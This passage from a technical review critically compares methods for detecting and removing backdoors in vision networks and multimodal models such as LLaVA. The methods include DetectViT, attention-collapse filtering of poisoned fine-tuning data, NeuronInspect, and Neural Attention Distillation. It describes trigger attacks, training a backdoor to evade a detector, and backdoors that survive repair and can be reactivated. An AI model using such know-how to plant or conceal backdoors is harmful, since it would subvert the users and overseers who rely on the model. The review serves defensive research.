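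They compared DetectViT with BackdoorIDS and four other methods. Three of these, TeCo, Scale-Up and PatchProc, change the image and check how the predicted label responds. TeCo applies corruptions such as blur, Scale-Up amplifies pixel values, and PatchProc drops or shuffles patches. These three need a fixed set of labels, so they can't handle captions. The fourth, DeDe, trains a second network to reconstruct the image from its embedding and flags images the network reconstructs badly.

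Each cell below gives the percentage of triggered images caught, the percentage of clean images flagged, and the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random triggered image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. BackdoorIDS has no AUC because it outputs only a yes or no.

| Attack | TeCo | Scale-Up | PatchProc | DeDe | BackdoorIDS | DetectViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
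| BadViT | 77.95 / 61.86 / 0.63 | 88.65 / 30.66 / 0.81 | 90.61 / 18.42 / 0.89 | 63.97 / 23.29 / 0.78 | 80.79 / 9.73 | 100.00 / 1.58 / 1.00 |
| TrojViT | 55.00 / 51.76 / 0.51 | 85.00 / 41.98 / 0.74 | 87.60 / 21.44 / 0.85 | 50.20 / 25.80 / 0.72 | 5.00 / 10.84 | 90.80 / 5.94 / 0.95 |
| BadCLIP | 99.20 / 39.52 / 0.89 | 91.84 / 65.03 / 0.66 | 86.97 / 26.78 / 0.82 | 55.12 / 27.97 / 0.69 | 93.24 / 16.88 | 100.00 / 0.17 / 1.00 |
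| BadVision | – | – | – | 7.00 / 29.68 / 0.50 | 96.00 / 15.96 | 96.00 / 3.00 / 0.99 |

DetectViT has by far the fewest false alarms for every attack. Its detection rate for BadVision is less certain than the others because it comes from only 100 triggered images. The figures for the rival methods may also depend on their settings. In the earlier paper, BackdoorIDS wrongly flagged more clean images than in this table, 25.76% in the BadCLIP test and 23.78% in the BadVision test. On five further attacks, including a clean-label attack and one that hides its trigger in the image's low frequencies, DetectViT caught 93.40% to 99.37% of triggered images and flagged 0.64% to 7.11% of clean ones.

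Huang and colleagues also tested each score alone. Each cell gives the percentages of triggered images caught and of clean images flagged:

| Attack | Consistency only | Entropy variance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100.00 / 0.54 | 80.35 / 1.06 | 100.00 / 1.58 |
| TrojViT | 90.40 / 4.22 | 44.20 / 1.76 | 90.80 / 5.94 |
| BadCLIP | 100.00 / 0.02 | 89.52 / 0.16 | 100.00 / 0.17 |
| BadVision | 0.00 / 0.00 | 96.00 / 3.00 | 96.00 / 3.00 |

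Consistency alone is enough to detect the three patch attacks, but it doesn't help detect BadVision. A defender who doesn't know the trigger needs both scores and must accept the false alarms from both. The combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of the separate rates, so the two scores wrongly flag almost entirely different clean images. For BadViT, adding the entropy variance nearly tripled the false alarms without catching any additional triggered images.

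The scores tend to peak in the deeper layers, so DetectViT might work as well without the shallow ones, but Huang and colleagues didn't try leaving out any layers. Doing so wouldn't necessarily locate the backdoor, because the layer that sets off the alarm may not be the one that contains it. The alarms for TrojViT, for example, come from attention layers that the attacker didn't change. Huang and colleagues expect their scores to respond to anything that disturbs attention, including adversarial images. An alarm therefore shows that an image has an unusual effect on attention, which might also happen in a clean network.

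### The choice of calibration images

If the scores of clean images follow a bell curve, a threshold three standard deviations above the average should wrongly flag about 0.13% of them. With two scores, the false-alarm rate should be at most about 0.27%. In the main table, only the BadCLIP test had a rate that low.

In the TrojViT test, DetectViT flagged 5.94% of clean images, even though 99.09% of clean images had a consistency score within three standard deviations of their own average. The bell curve is therefore a reasonable approximation for these scores, and assuming it can't explain most of the excess false alarms. A more likely cause is that the thresholds come from a different collection of images, whose scores have a different average and spread.

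For the main results, Huang and colleagues used 128 images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. With six other collections, DetectViT still detected every triggered image in the BadCLIP test, but the false-alarm rate rose from 0.17% to between 2.65% and 8.52%. The median rate across all seven collections was 6.34%. In the TrojViT test, the false-alarm rate reached 20.33% with 64 photographs of food.

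Huang and colleagues conclude that users can choose freely among such collections. Their conclusion holds for the detection rate, but in the BadCLIP test the false-alarm rate varies by a factor of 50 depending on the collection. A defender could avoid much of this uncertainty by calibrating with images from the system's normal use, if enough of them are known to be clean.

### How many alarms are real

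The number of real alarms depends heavily on how common triggered images are. Let p be the share of triggered images, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are false is then:

```
false share = f × (1 − p) / (f × (1 − p) + d × p)
```

In its best result, DetectViT detects 100% of triggered images (d) and wrongly flags 0.17% of clean ones (f). If 500 of 10,000 images carry a trigger, the 5% that Huang and colleagues used, DetectViT detects all 500 and wrongly flags about 16 of the 9,500 clean images, so about 3% of the 516 alarms are false. If only one of the 10,000 carries a trigger, DetectViT raises about 17 false alarms and one real one, so 94% of the alarms are false.

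With five of the six other collections, the false alarms outnumber the real ones even in the first case. The table shows two of them beside iNaturalist:

| Calibration images | False-alarm rate | False alarms with 500 triggered images | False alarms with 1 triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.17% | 16 of 516 | 17 of 18 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 6.34% | 602 of 1,102 | 634 of 635 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 8.52% | 809 of 1,309 | 852 of 853 |

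A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.17% can still be useful. A person could look at the 18 flagged images in a few minutes and would probably notice a visible patch, though not a faint pattern. A pasting test like *SentiNet*'s could also check them automatically. If it wrongly confirmed 5% of clean images, and its errors were independent of DetectViT's, fewer than one of the 17 false alarms would remain on average.

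The total number of alarms can also reveal an attack. If the false-alarm rate is stable, 10,000 clean images should produce about 17 alarms, give or take 4. An attacker who used the trigger 13 times would raise the total to about 30, which would stand out even though no single alarm is convincing. An attacker who needs the backdoor to work only once would not noticeably change the total.

### Attackers who know the scores

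An attacker who controls the training can try to plant a backdoor that DetectViT doesn't detect. Huang and colleagues tested this by penalising high scores on triggered images during training. When they penalised only the consistency score in BadViT and BadCLIP, the entropy variance rose instead, and DetectViT still flagged every triggered image.

Penalising both scores had more effect. BadViT kept an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy fell from 83.04% to 40.66%, and DetectViT still caught all its triggered images. The ASR of BadCLIP fell from 99.99% to 14.93%. TrojViT doesn't train the encoder, so its results didn't change and don't really test an adaptive attacker.

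Huang and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the scores without destroying the attack. When they penalised only the entropy variance in BadVision, DetectViT caught none of the triggered images, the backdoor still worked on 35% of them, and the quality of captions for clean images hardly changed. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, an attacker with three attempts would succeed at least once 73% of the time. In its weakened form, BadCLIP also kept normal accuracy on clean images, and only 0.32% of its triggered images were caught. Huang and colleagues reported one result for each combination of penalties, so a milder penalty might give an attacker a better balance between avoiding detection and keeping the backdoor effective.

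The DetectViT paper acknowledges two further limits. The method can't be applied directly to networks without a CLS token, and it isn't designed for triggers that are natural features of an image. If the trigger were an unusual kind of scene, for example, no artificial pattern would disturb the attention heads.

### Attention collapse in multimodal models

Rong and colleagues used attention to find triggered images in training data. In their scenario, a customer uploads images, questions and answers to a company, which uses them to fine-tune (further train) an existing multimodal model. Some of the images carry a trigger and are paired with the attacker's chosen text as the answer. The company has all the triggered images but doesn't know which they are.

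The company first fine-tunes the model on all the examples, including the poisoned ones, so that the backdoor forms. It then runs the same examples through the model and maps the attention from the position where the answer begins to the image tokens. Rong and colleagues found that attention on clean images spreads over the relevant parts of the picture and stays fairly stable from layer to layer. On triggered images, it gradually shifts to the trigger, which they call attention collapse.

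The collapse appears only at some layers, which Rong and colleagues don't list. They select layers by entropy, as described earlier, keeping those where the separation between the two groups of images is at least 2.0. They then average each image's entropy over the selected layers and divide the images into two groups. The company discards the low-entropy group and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest.

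Tests of other thresholds on LLaVA, using a collection of science questions, show how much the choice of layers matters. Precision is the share of discarded images that carried a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered images that the method discarded.

| Minimum separation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all layers) | 48.13% | 95.17% |
| 0.5 | 67.78% | 94.52% |
| 1.0 | 96.90% | 90.66% |
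| 1.5 | 97.75% | 90.82% |
| 2.0 | 98.82% | 94.69% |
| 2.5 | 96.74% | 95.65% |
| 3.0 | No layer qualified | No layer qualified |

The collection had 6,218 training images, about 622 of them with a trigger. Using all layers, the company would discard about 640 clean images along with the triggered ones. With a threshold of 2.0, it would discard about seven clean images. Many layers therefore respond too weakly to help, but without the layer numbers we can't tell whether they are shallow or deep. Any threshold from 1.0 to 2.5 works well here, but a company couldn't compare thresholds this way itself, because calculating precision requires knowing which images carry the trigger.

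For the main tests, Rong and colleagues put a small black square in the centre of 10% of the training images. They fine-tuned LLaVA and another multimodal model, InternVL, on four collections:

| Model and collection | Precision | Recall | ASR without filtering | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, science questions | 98.82% | 94.69% | 97.32% | 0.05% |
| LLaVA, diagrams | 99.87% | 86.40% | 87.85% | 0.00% |
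| LLaVA, photo captions | 95.82% | 80.30% | 82.80% | 1.40% |
| LLaVA, satellite images | 99.80% | 99.40% | 99.90% | 0.00% |
| InternVL, science questions | 92.40% | 97.91% | 97.12% | 8.97% |
| InternVL, diagrams | 98.91% | 91.00% | 92.13% | 6.87% |
| InternVL, photo captions | 95.74% | 82.00% | 76.60% | 12.40% |
| InternVL, satellite images | 99.11% | 99.80% | 99.76% | 7.18% |

The filter doesn't have to find every triggered image. In the first LLaVA test, about 33 of them remained, and the backdoor almost never worked. In the satellite test with InternVL, only about two of 1,000 triggered images remained, yet the ASR was still 7.18%. The number of missed images evidently doesn't determine how often the backdoor works, and Rong and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two models.

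More varied patches reduced the precision of filtering to 80.10% with a fine checkerboard and 78.81% with several patches spread over the image, although the ASR stayed below 2% in both cases. Rong and colleagues did not test a trigger that covers the whole image, and low entropy is a poor sign of such a trigger. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang and colleagues make this objection to methods that look for concentrated attention.

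The method also needs many images to compare. When Rong and colleagues replaced the comparison between groups with a fixed entropy threshold of 4.5, F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from 99.60 to 28.99 for LLaVA on satellite images. Entropy that is unusually low in one collection may be normal in another, so the method would be much less reliable for a single incoming image.

### Flagging a network from clean images

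A company that fine-tunes on poisoned data has the triggered images, but a user who downloads a finished network usually doesn't. In *NeuronInspect*, Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) tried to find the backdoor in such a network using only clean images.

Each class the network can output has its own map, which shows how much a slight change to each pixel would raise that class's score. These maps could reveal a trigger even when the image is clean. If the network has learned that a pattern in the bottom right corner means class 0, the map for class 0 may be bright in that corner for every image, while the map for "frog" changes with the picture.

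NeuronInspect looks for a class whose maps have low total brightness, form a smooth area and stay the same from image to image. It combines these three features into one score per class, then flags any class whose score is below the median by more than twice the typical distance from the median.

Huang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect on German traffic signs, using 20 networks with square triggers of various sizes, patterns and positions. It identified the correct target class in all of them, with indices between 3.04 and 4.03. It also detected a translucent trigger covering the whole image, with an index of 2.24. Neural Cleanse, an older method that searches for a small pattern sending images to a given class, missed that trigger and the largest squares.

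This evidence is weakest on false alarms. Huang and colleagues report results for only two clean networks, one for traffic signs with an index of 1.34 and one for handwritten digits with an index of 1.77. Two networks are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Each of the 43 traffic-sign classes is a chance for an outlier. If the class scores were independent and followed a bell curve, and the index counted standard deviations, 63% of clean traffic-sign networks would have at least one class below the threshold. For the ten digits, the figure would be 21%. The real rates could be much lower, but only tests on many clean networks would show this.

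The three features also needed careful weighting. In one traffic-sign test, brightness or smoothness alone found nothing, and persistence alone flagged two untargeted classes along with the target. Persistence was weighted ten times as heavily for traffic signs as for digits, so a defender with an unfamiliar network wouldn't know which weights to use.

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, argue that maps of individual images can't expose a backdoor if the defender doesn't know whether the trigger is present. This is right for activation maps and Grad-CAM, which show how the network responds to what is in the picture. NeuronInspect's results show that the claim is too strong for pixel gradients.

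Their own method builds a picture of a class without explaining any particular image. It starts from a black picture and repeatedly adjusts it so that its pattern pushes many different images towards the chosen class. They tried it on three backdoored VGG-16 networks with visible triggers. In the example they describe, a Nike logo made the network classify images as "castle", and the picture for "castle" showed recognisable traces of the logo. A person has to spot such traces, since the method doesn't score them. Each picture took about 19 minutes to compute, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take about 13 days.

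A network can pass all these tests and still have a backdoor. Pixel gradients show only the effect of slight changes, and a trigger may have no effect until it is nearly complete. Suppose a channel counts how many of the checkerboard's nine pixels are in place, subtracts 8 and sets negative results to zero. On a clean image with three matching pixels, the output is 0, and it stays 0 if any one pixel changes slightly. The map is dark in that corner, even though the full checkerboard would raise the output to 1. Real networks are rarely this simple, and those in the NeuronInspect tests did leave traces, but an attacker who controls the training could try to remove them.

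Self-attention maps also can't show that a network is free of backdoors. Subramanya and colleagues backdoored a transformer by changing only its last layer, which left its self-attention maps identical to the clean model's. No method that uses only those maps could distinguish the two.

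## Judging whether a repair has removed the backdoor

A defender who can't rule out a backdoor can still try to remove it, because many repairs need only a small set of clean images and no knowledge of the trigger. It is harder to tell whether the repair worked. Li and colleagues' repair, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), trains the backdoored network to match another network's activation maps, and they judged the result by looking at the same kind of map.

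### Neural Attention Distillation

Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In NAD, the defender has the backdoored network and 5% of the clean training images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on these images and freezes it as the teacher. The student is the original backdoored network. It trains on the same images, both to classify them correctly and to reproduce the teacher's activation maps at the end of each of the three groups of layers:

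```
loss = classification error + β × (D_1 + D_2 + D_3)
```

D_1, D_2 and D_3 are the distances between the two networks' normalised maps at each group, and β sets their weight. The student's inputs during the repair never contain the trigger.

Li and colleagues compared NAD with three other repairs on WRN-16-1. Fine-tuning continues training on the clean images. Fine-pruning removes the less informative channels from the last convolutional layer before fine-tuning. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) trains a path of accurate networks and keeps one from partway along it. In this test, the path started and ended at the backdoored network. The table gives the ASR after each repair. The reflection attack used German traffic signs, and the other attacks used CIFAR-10.

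| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (checkerboard) | 100% | 17.18% | 99.73% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
| Trojan (computed patch) | 100% | 71.76% | 41.00% | 41.25% | 19.63% |
| Blended pattern | 99.97% | 36.60% | 93.62% | 64.33% | 4.04% |
| Clean-label | 99.21% | 75.08% | 29.88% | 32.95% | 9.18% |
| Sine wave | 99.91% | 9.18% | 74.26% | 1.62% | 2.52% |
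| Reflection | 95.16% | 14.38% | 63.49% | 8.76% | 3.18% |
| Mean ASR | 99.04% | 37.36% | 67.00% | 25.59% | 7.22% |
| Mean clean accuracy | 83.50% | 80.61% | 80.50% | 79.81% | 80.83% |

NAD had by far the lowest mean ASR and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. With only 1% of the training set available as clean images instead of 5%, however, the mean ASR after NAD was 35.93%.

The results also depend on β, which Li and colleagues set separately for each attack. A real defender doesn't know the attack, so Li and colleagues suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) reports that on ImageNet, raising β from 5,000 to 10,000 lowered the ASR of a blended pattern from 88.34% to 2.99%, but clean accuracy fell from 79.98% to 53.75%. For WaNet, the same change lowered the ASR only from 76.06% to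 28.58%, and accuracy fell by about five points. A defender who accepted a loss of five points would therefore get very different protection against the two attacks, without knowing which one they faced.

### Why matching the maps helps

The teacher is a poorly repaired network. If it resembled the fine-tuned network in the table, it still gave the target label to three quarters of the triggered images in the clean-label attack. Its student did so for only 9.18%, so the student did not simply copy the teacher's behaviour on triggered images.

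Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning weakens the teacher's response to the trigger, and that adding up squared activations lets this weakening accumulate in the student. Their other tests only partly support this explanation. When they ran NAD for 20 passes over the data, the student resembled the teacher too closely, so they recommend stopping at around the fifth pass. Repeating the whole procedure did not lower the ASR further and sometimes raised it by about two points. Partially repairing the teacher can't be essential, because teachers trained from scratch on the 5% of clean images worked too. With those teachers, the BadNets ASR fell to between 2.95% and 4.68%, although clean accuracy fell to between 74.53% and 79.07%.

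When Li and colleagues trained the student to match raw channel activations instead of attention maps, the BadNets attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% for maps in the same test. They explain that the channels used by the backdoor are nearly inactive on clean images, which leaves little to match, whereas a map combines all the channels and can pass a training signal even to inactive ones.

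The second half of that explanation is doubtful for squared maps. A channel's direct effect on the sum of squares is proportional to its own value, so a silent channel gets no direct signal from the map either. The explanation also doesn't account for why matching raw activations left far more of the backdoor in place than fine-tuning alone, which reached 17.18%.

Another possible explanation is that matching raw activations channel by channel discourages large changes in the student. The teacher began as a copy of the student, so their channels probably still have similar values on clean images. Matching maps constrains only the squared total across channels at each position. Channel values of 3 and 0 give the same total as 0 and 3, so the student can rearrange its channels, which may remove the backdoor. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they compared maps with raw activations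 for only one attack.

### Matching maps at different depths

NAD compares each group's map only with the teacher's map at the same group. Xia and colleagues also match the relations between depths. They treat a network's maps as the nodes of a graph, and the distance between each pair of maps as an edge. A network with three groups has three edges. The repair adds a penalty when the student's edges differ from the teacher's:

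```
edge(i, j) = ‖ map_i − map_j ‖   (after resizing both maps to one grid)
edge loss  = average over all pairs of (teacher's edge − student's edge)²
```

Another penalty compares each student map with every teacher map and counts a pair more heavily if a small set of learned weights indicates that the two maps are related.

Xia and colleagues added these parts one at a time on WRN-16-1, again with six attacks and 5% clean data:

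| Repair | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.53% | 81.66% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.29% | 79.31% |
| With same-depth maps (NAD) | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| With edges as well | 3.03% | 79.88% |
| Full method | 2.41% | 80.38% |

The edges helped more than the original method of matching maps. NAD's advantage over fine-tuning shrank from about 30 points in the 2021 results to 0.59 points, and for the sine-wave trigger NAD did worse than fine-tuning (11.78% against 9.12%). One reason may be that Xia and colleagues fine-tuned for an extra ten passes, starting from the teacher. Two of their attacks were also weak before any repair, with an ASR of only 45.94% for the clean-label backdoor and 79.42% for the blended pattern.

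*From Toxic to Trustworthy* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes FTT, a repair that needs no separate teacher. FTT cuts the network into sections and attaches a small classifier to each shallow one. During training, every classifier learns the correct labels of the clean images, and the attention map in each shallow branch is trained to match the map from the deepest section. The defender removes the extra classifiers afterwards.

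FTT has an optional second stage that uses the original, partly poisoned training set without its labels. The network labels a slightly altered copy of each image, and if it is confident enough, it learns to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. This stage requires the poisoned images, which someone who downloads a finished network may not have.

Zhang and colleagues tested FTT on PreActResNet-18, a larger network on which earlier repairs had struggled:

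| Attack | Fine-tuning | NAD | FTT, first stage | FTT, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.29% | 1.57% | 0.82% | 0.72% |
| Blended pattern | 94.14% | 48.14% | 8.42% | 0.97% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 93.57% | 75.47% | 3.79% | 0.57% |
| ATTEQ-NN | 99.47% | 99.27% | 8.41% | 6.74% |
| WaNet | 14.65% | 22.98% | 1.03% | 0.42% |
| Mean ASR | 60.62% | 49.49% | 4.49% | 1.89% |

NAD's results varied widely around the mean of 49.49%. It removed the patch trigger almost completely but had practically no effect on ATTEQ-NN, an attack that places its trigger according to the features of the images. It clearly beat fine-tuning on only two of the five attacks. Zhang and colleagues also reported results for WRN-16-1, but the WRN-16-1 figures for NAD and fine-tuning are identical to those from 2021, so they probably did not rerun those repairs.

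### The maps beside the attack success rates

Li and colleagues mapped their two example images, one from the BadNets attack and one from the clean-label attack, again after each repair. The table compares their reading of the deepest maps with the ASR they measured:

| Repair | BadNets: attention to the trigger | BadNets ASR | Clean-label: attention moved away | Clean-label ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
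| Fine-pruning | Remains, by implication | 99.73% | No | 29.88% |
| Fine-tuning | Almost none | 17.18% | No | 75.08% |
| MCR | Almost none | 4.65% | Yes | 32.95% |
| NAD | Almost none | 4.77% | Yes | 9.18% |

For BadNets, the maps separate the repair that failed completely from the three that worked at least partly. But they don't show that the backdoor still worked on about one image in six after fine-tuning, more than three times as often as after MCR or NAD.

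For the clean-label attack, MCR and fine-pruning were about equally effective, but only MCR looks successful in the attention maps, where it appears to have moved attention away from the trigger. Fine-pruning's ASR was three points lower, so ranking the two repairs by their maps puts them in the wrong order, although a gap that small may be chance.

A single image could easily produce both results. After fine-tuning, the BadNets trigger failed on about 83% of images, so it would probably fail on a randomly chosen one. That image's map could then look clean even if the map tracked the network's answer perfectly. After fine-pruning and after MCR, the clean-label trigger still worked on roughly 30% of images. If the two repairs failed independently, the trigger would have about a 20% chance of working on a random image after fine-pruning but not after MCR. Li and colleagues did not report the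 label each repaired network gave the pictured image, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

The maps may also have shown the layer's response accurately but been misleading about the network's output, since a repair that mainly changes the final step, where the class scores are computed, could lower the attack success rate while the corner stays bright.

In the clean-label maps, Li and colleagues also found that NAD's map was brighter than MCR's away from the trigger, and they took this as more evidence that NAD was the better repair. Their conclusion agrees with the ASR, but brightness away from the trigger is a different criterion from darkness on it. If researchers choose the criterion after seeing the ASR, they can make almost any set of maps agree with it.

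Single maps can therefore reveal a gross failure when the trigger is a patch in a known place, but they can't rank repairs that partly worked. Around 100 triggered images would be enough to distinguish an ASR of 17% from one of 5%, since the gap would be nearly three times its standard error. A map score averaged over the same images might do as well if it tracks the network's prediction from image to image. No realistic number of maps would separate MCR from NAD on BadNets. Their ASRs differ by 0.12 points, or about 11 of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class. That gap is smaller than the discrepancy in NAD's own ASR for this attack, which is 4.77% in one of the paper's tables and 3.81% in another.

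Li and colleagues could have run a broader test, because their six attacks and four repairs gave 24 repaired networks with known attack success rates to compare with a map score. Three of the attacks use spread-out triggers and would need a score other than the trigger share.

### Deep or shallow layers

Li and colleagues write that NAD erases the trigger more effectively in the deeper layers, such as the third group. Zhang and colleagues claim that FTT is more effective in the shallower layers. In their maps of an ATTEQ-NN image, the other repaired networks still focused on the trigger at the third layer, while the FTT network focused on the object's outline. They also saw more of the outline in the FTT network's first two layers.

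The claims don't contradict each other, because each compares one repair with its own set of rivals:

| | NAD (2021) | FTT (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Images mapped | One BadNets, one clean-label | One ATTEQ-NN |
| Trigger | In the corner, away from the object | Overlaps the object |
| Reported advantage | Deep layers | Shallow layers |
| What the training matches | Teacher and student at equal depth | Shallow sections and the deepest one |

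Even within the 2021 paper, the evidence that NAD does better in deep layers is weak. On the BadNets image, fine-tuning and MCR also left almost no attention on the trigger in the third group. On the clean-label image, MCR also moved attention away from the trigger. NAD does better than all three other methods only in the comparison of brightness away from the trigger.

FTT's attention maps are harder to interpret because the trigger lies on the object. A map that brightens along the object's outline may still cover part of the trigger, as would an ordinary map of the object. The attack success rate is much clearer than the maps here. FTT's first stage reduced it to 8.41%, while NAD left it at 99.27%.

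A repair may not need to darken the trigger in shallow layers, since it could leave their ordinary response to a high-contrast patch in place and stop the later layers from using it. FTT trains its shallow sections to resemble the deepest one, which could suppress edges of every kind. A repaired network's shallow map should match that of a clean network on the same triggered image, but neither paper describes such a map.

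### Maps that a repair was trained to match

NAD, the graph method and FTT all train a network to produce certain maps, so the repaired network's maps may look good for that reason alone. This concern is limited because all three train on clean images, while the check uses a triggered one. They therefore don't directly train the network to produce a dark corner on a triggered image. If the backdoor's channels were inactive on every clean image, the student's maps could match the teacher's perfectly with the backdoor intact, and the trigger would still light up the corner.

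The comparison between NAD and other repairs is less fair. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and MCR don't use attention maps in training, whereas NAD trains on the same layers and the same sum of squares that the pictures show. NAD may therefore have changed the total response at those three layers more than the information behind it. A check that used plain sums, layers between those three, or Grad-CAM would be more independent.

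The network from the raw-activation experiment was also trained to agree with the teacher on clean images, but its backdoor remained almost fully effective. If its map on a triggered image is bright over the trigger, then agreement on clean images isn't enough by itself to make the later map look good. Li and colleagues reported its ASR but no map, so this part of the question is unresolved.

To explain why their graph method works, Xia and colleagues compared the graphs of different networks for one BadNets image. The edges between neighbouring groups were 0.890 and 0.873 for the teacher, 0.913 and 0.794 for the full method, and 0.984 and 0.734 for NAD. The full method is closer to the teacher than NAD is, as expected, since its loss penalises differences from the teacher. But closeness to the teacher is a poor measure of repair when the aim is to do better than the teacher. After extra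 fine-tuning, the teacher's own ASR on BadNets was 4.56%, against 2.10% for the full method.

### Results in later benchmarks

The 2021 results came from one small network, and each later paper chose its own attacks and settings. *BackdoorBench* (2024) attributes unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions to these differences, and addresses them by putting 20 attacks and 32 defences into one codebase.

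NAD remains a common baseline, but it is no longer among the best repairs. A comparison in *NT-ML* (2025) gives these results, with the new NT-ML method in the last column:

| Attack | Fine-tuning | NAD | NT-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.64% | 3.74% | 1.84% |
| WaNet | 0.86% | 0.94% | 0.89% |
| BPP | 2.22% | 4.70% | 2.57% |
| Clean-label (label-consistent) | 54.37% | 44.86% | 1.92% |
| Reflection | 3.92% | 4.24% | 3.62% |
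| Narcissus | 14.11% | 13.34% | 8.96% |

The mean attack success rate is 13.2% for fine-tuning and 12.0% for Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), so matching the attention maps lowered it by only 1.2 points. Clean accuracy was about 2.5 points higher with NAD, which may be the more useful gain. Some recent papers no longer include NAD in their comparisons. For example, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares its method with eight other repairs, but not with NAD.

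The setting can matter more than the choice of repair. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested fine-tuning and NAD against BadNets in two set-ups. With BackdoorBench's own pipeline, the ASR was 1.5% after fine-tuning and 1.4% after NAD. In their own set-up, with a ResNet-18 and half the share of poisoned images, it was 37% after fine-tuning and 48% after NAD. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the cause isn't clear, but NAD evidently doesn't always remove even the simplest backdoor. *NT-ML*, *TARE* and the 2025 paper on trigger-activated changes don't list the graph method or FTT among the repairs they compare, so the evidence for those two methods still comes mainly from the papers that introduced them.

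Xu and colleagues also found a problem with how benchmarks measure the damage a repair does to a network. Benchmarks usually report the drop in clean accuracy, but a repair may change the accuracy of any network, whether or not it has a backdoor. They therefore ran each repair on a twin, a network trained in the same way but with almost no poisoned images and no working backdoor. In BackdoorBench's BadNets test, fine-tuning lowered the clean accuracy of the backdoored networks by 2.10 points and that of the twins by only 0.13. For WaNet and two other attacks, BackdoorBench took the training schedule from much longer runs and stopped before the first planned cut in the learning rate, so the backdoored networks had unusually low accuracy before the repair. Fine-tuning then raised their accuracy, which made the repair appear harmless in the published tables.

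A twin network that never had a backdoor would also be a useful control for attention maps. If a repair darkens the corner of the twin's map just as much, the darkening doesn't show that the repair removed a backdoor.

### What a low success rate leaves open

Even a clean network puts some triggered images in the target class by mistake, so an ASR of zero is not quite the right goal for a repair. After NAD, the BadNets network classified 81.17% of clean images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 2% of images from other classes would receive the target label without any backdoor. Slightly more than half of the remaining 4.77% ASR would then be due to the trigger.

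A low ASR can also come from a ruined network. A network that labels every image a lorry has an ASR of 0% for any other target label, so Xu and colleagues also require a minimum level of accuracy. Even with high clean accuracy, a repaired network may still misclassify triggered images. *NT-ML* also reports what appears to be the accuracy on triggered images. For the reflection attack after NAD, this is only 41.53%, although the ASR is 4.24%, so roughly half of the triggered images received a wrong label other than the target. The reflections may simply hide the objects, since the other repairs had similar figures.

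The more serious doubt is whether the backdoor is gone or only dormant. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained repaired networks on a set that included a few triggered images. The networks had a low ASR after repair, but they quickly regained the backdoor. Clean networks given the same retraining did not acquire it, so the repaired ones must have kept something that made relearning easy. Networks repaired with the true trigger and correct labels also resisted, which shows that a more thorough removal is possible. Min and colleagues didn't test NAD, but all five practical repairs they tried had this weakness.

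A backdoor can also respond to patterns other than its original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that such patterns often still produced the target label after repairs including fine-tuning and NAD had suppressed the original trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) found that its own repair and two other recent ones all remained somewhat vulnerable to reactivation of the backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues measured the success of orthogonalisation in vision transformers using the original trigger, so it is unclear whether other patterns could still activate the backdoor.

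Testing a repaired network with altered triggers requires a clean network for comparison, because specially computed patterns can cause errors even in networks that have no backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) made this comparison in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* and found that altered triggers often worked on clean networks too, though less often than on repaired ones. Only the difference between the two success rates is evidence of a surviving backdoor.

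Zhu and colleagues also looked for the dormant backdoor inside the network, which is what a map after repair is supposed to reveal. At each layer, they picked the channels that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network. They then measured how similar these channels' activations on triggered images were in the repaired network and in a clean one. With S for the similarity to the backdoored network, which is 1 for identical activations, their backdoor existence coefficient is:

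```
coefficient = average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)
```

The coefficient is 0 for a clean network and 1 for the untreated backdoored network. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.85 in the repaired network and 0.40 in the clean one, that layer contributes (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75. The coefficient stayed well above zero in repaired networks with a low attack success rate (ASR). For most attacks, it also correlated strongly with how easily the backdoor could be reactivated, although each correlation covers only a handful of repairs.

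The coefficient was especially high for FST, a repair that resets the network's final layer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FST mainly breaks the link between the internal response and the answer. The repaired network's activation map might well stay bright over a patch trigger even when the ASR is close to zero. The map would then give a useful warning that a researcher relying only on the ASR would miss.

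A dark activation map is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the map adds up all the channels and a weak response in a few of them can disappear in the total. The coefficient follows selected channels and subtracts a clean network's response. Briefly retraining many repaired networks that all have a low ASR would show whether those with more attention left on the trigger regain the backdoor sooner.

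## When the maps mislead

After some of the repairs that Li and colleagues tested, the maps and the ASR supported different conclusions. More generally, a researcher can compute a map correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The cause may be the trigger, the mapping method, the choice of images or a network built to produce misleading maps, and each requires a different check.

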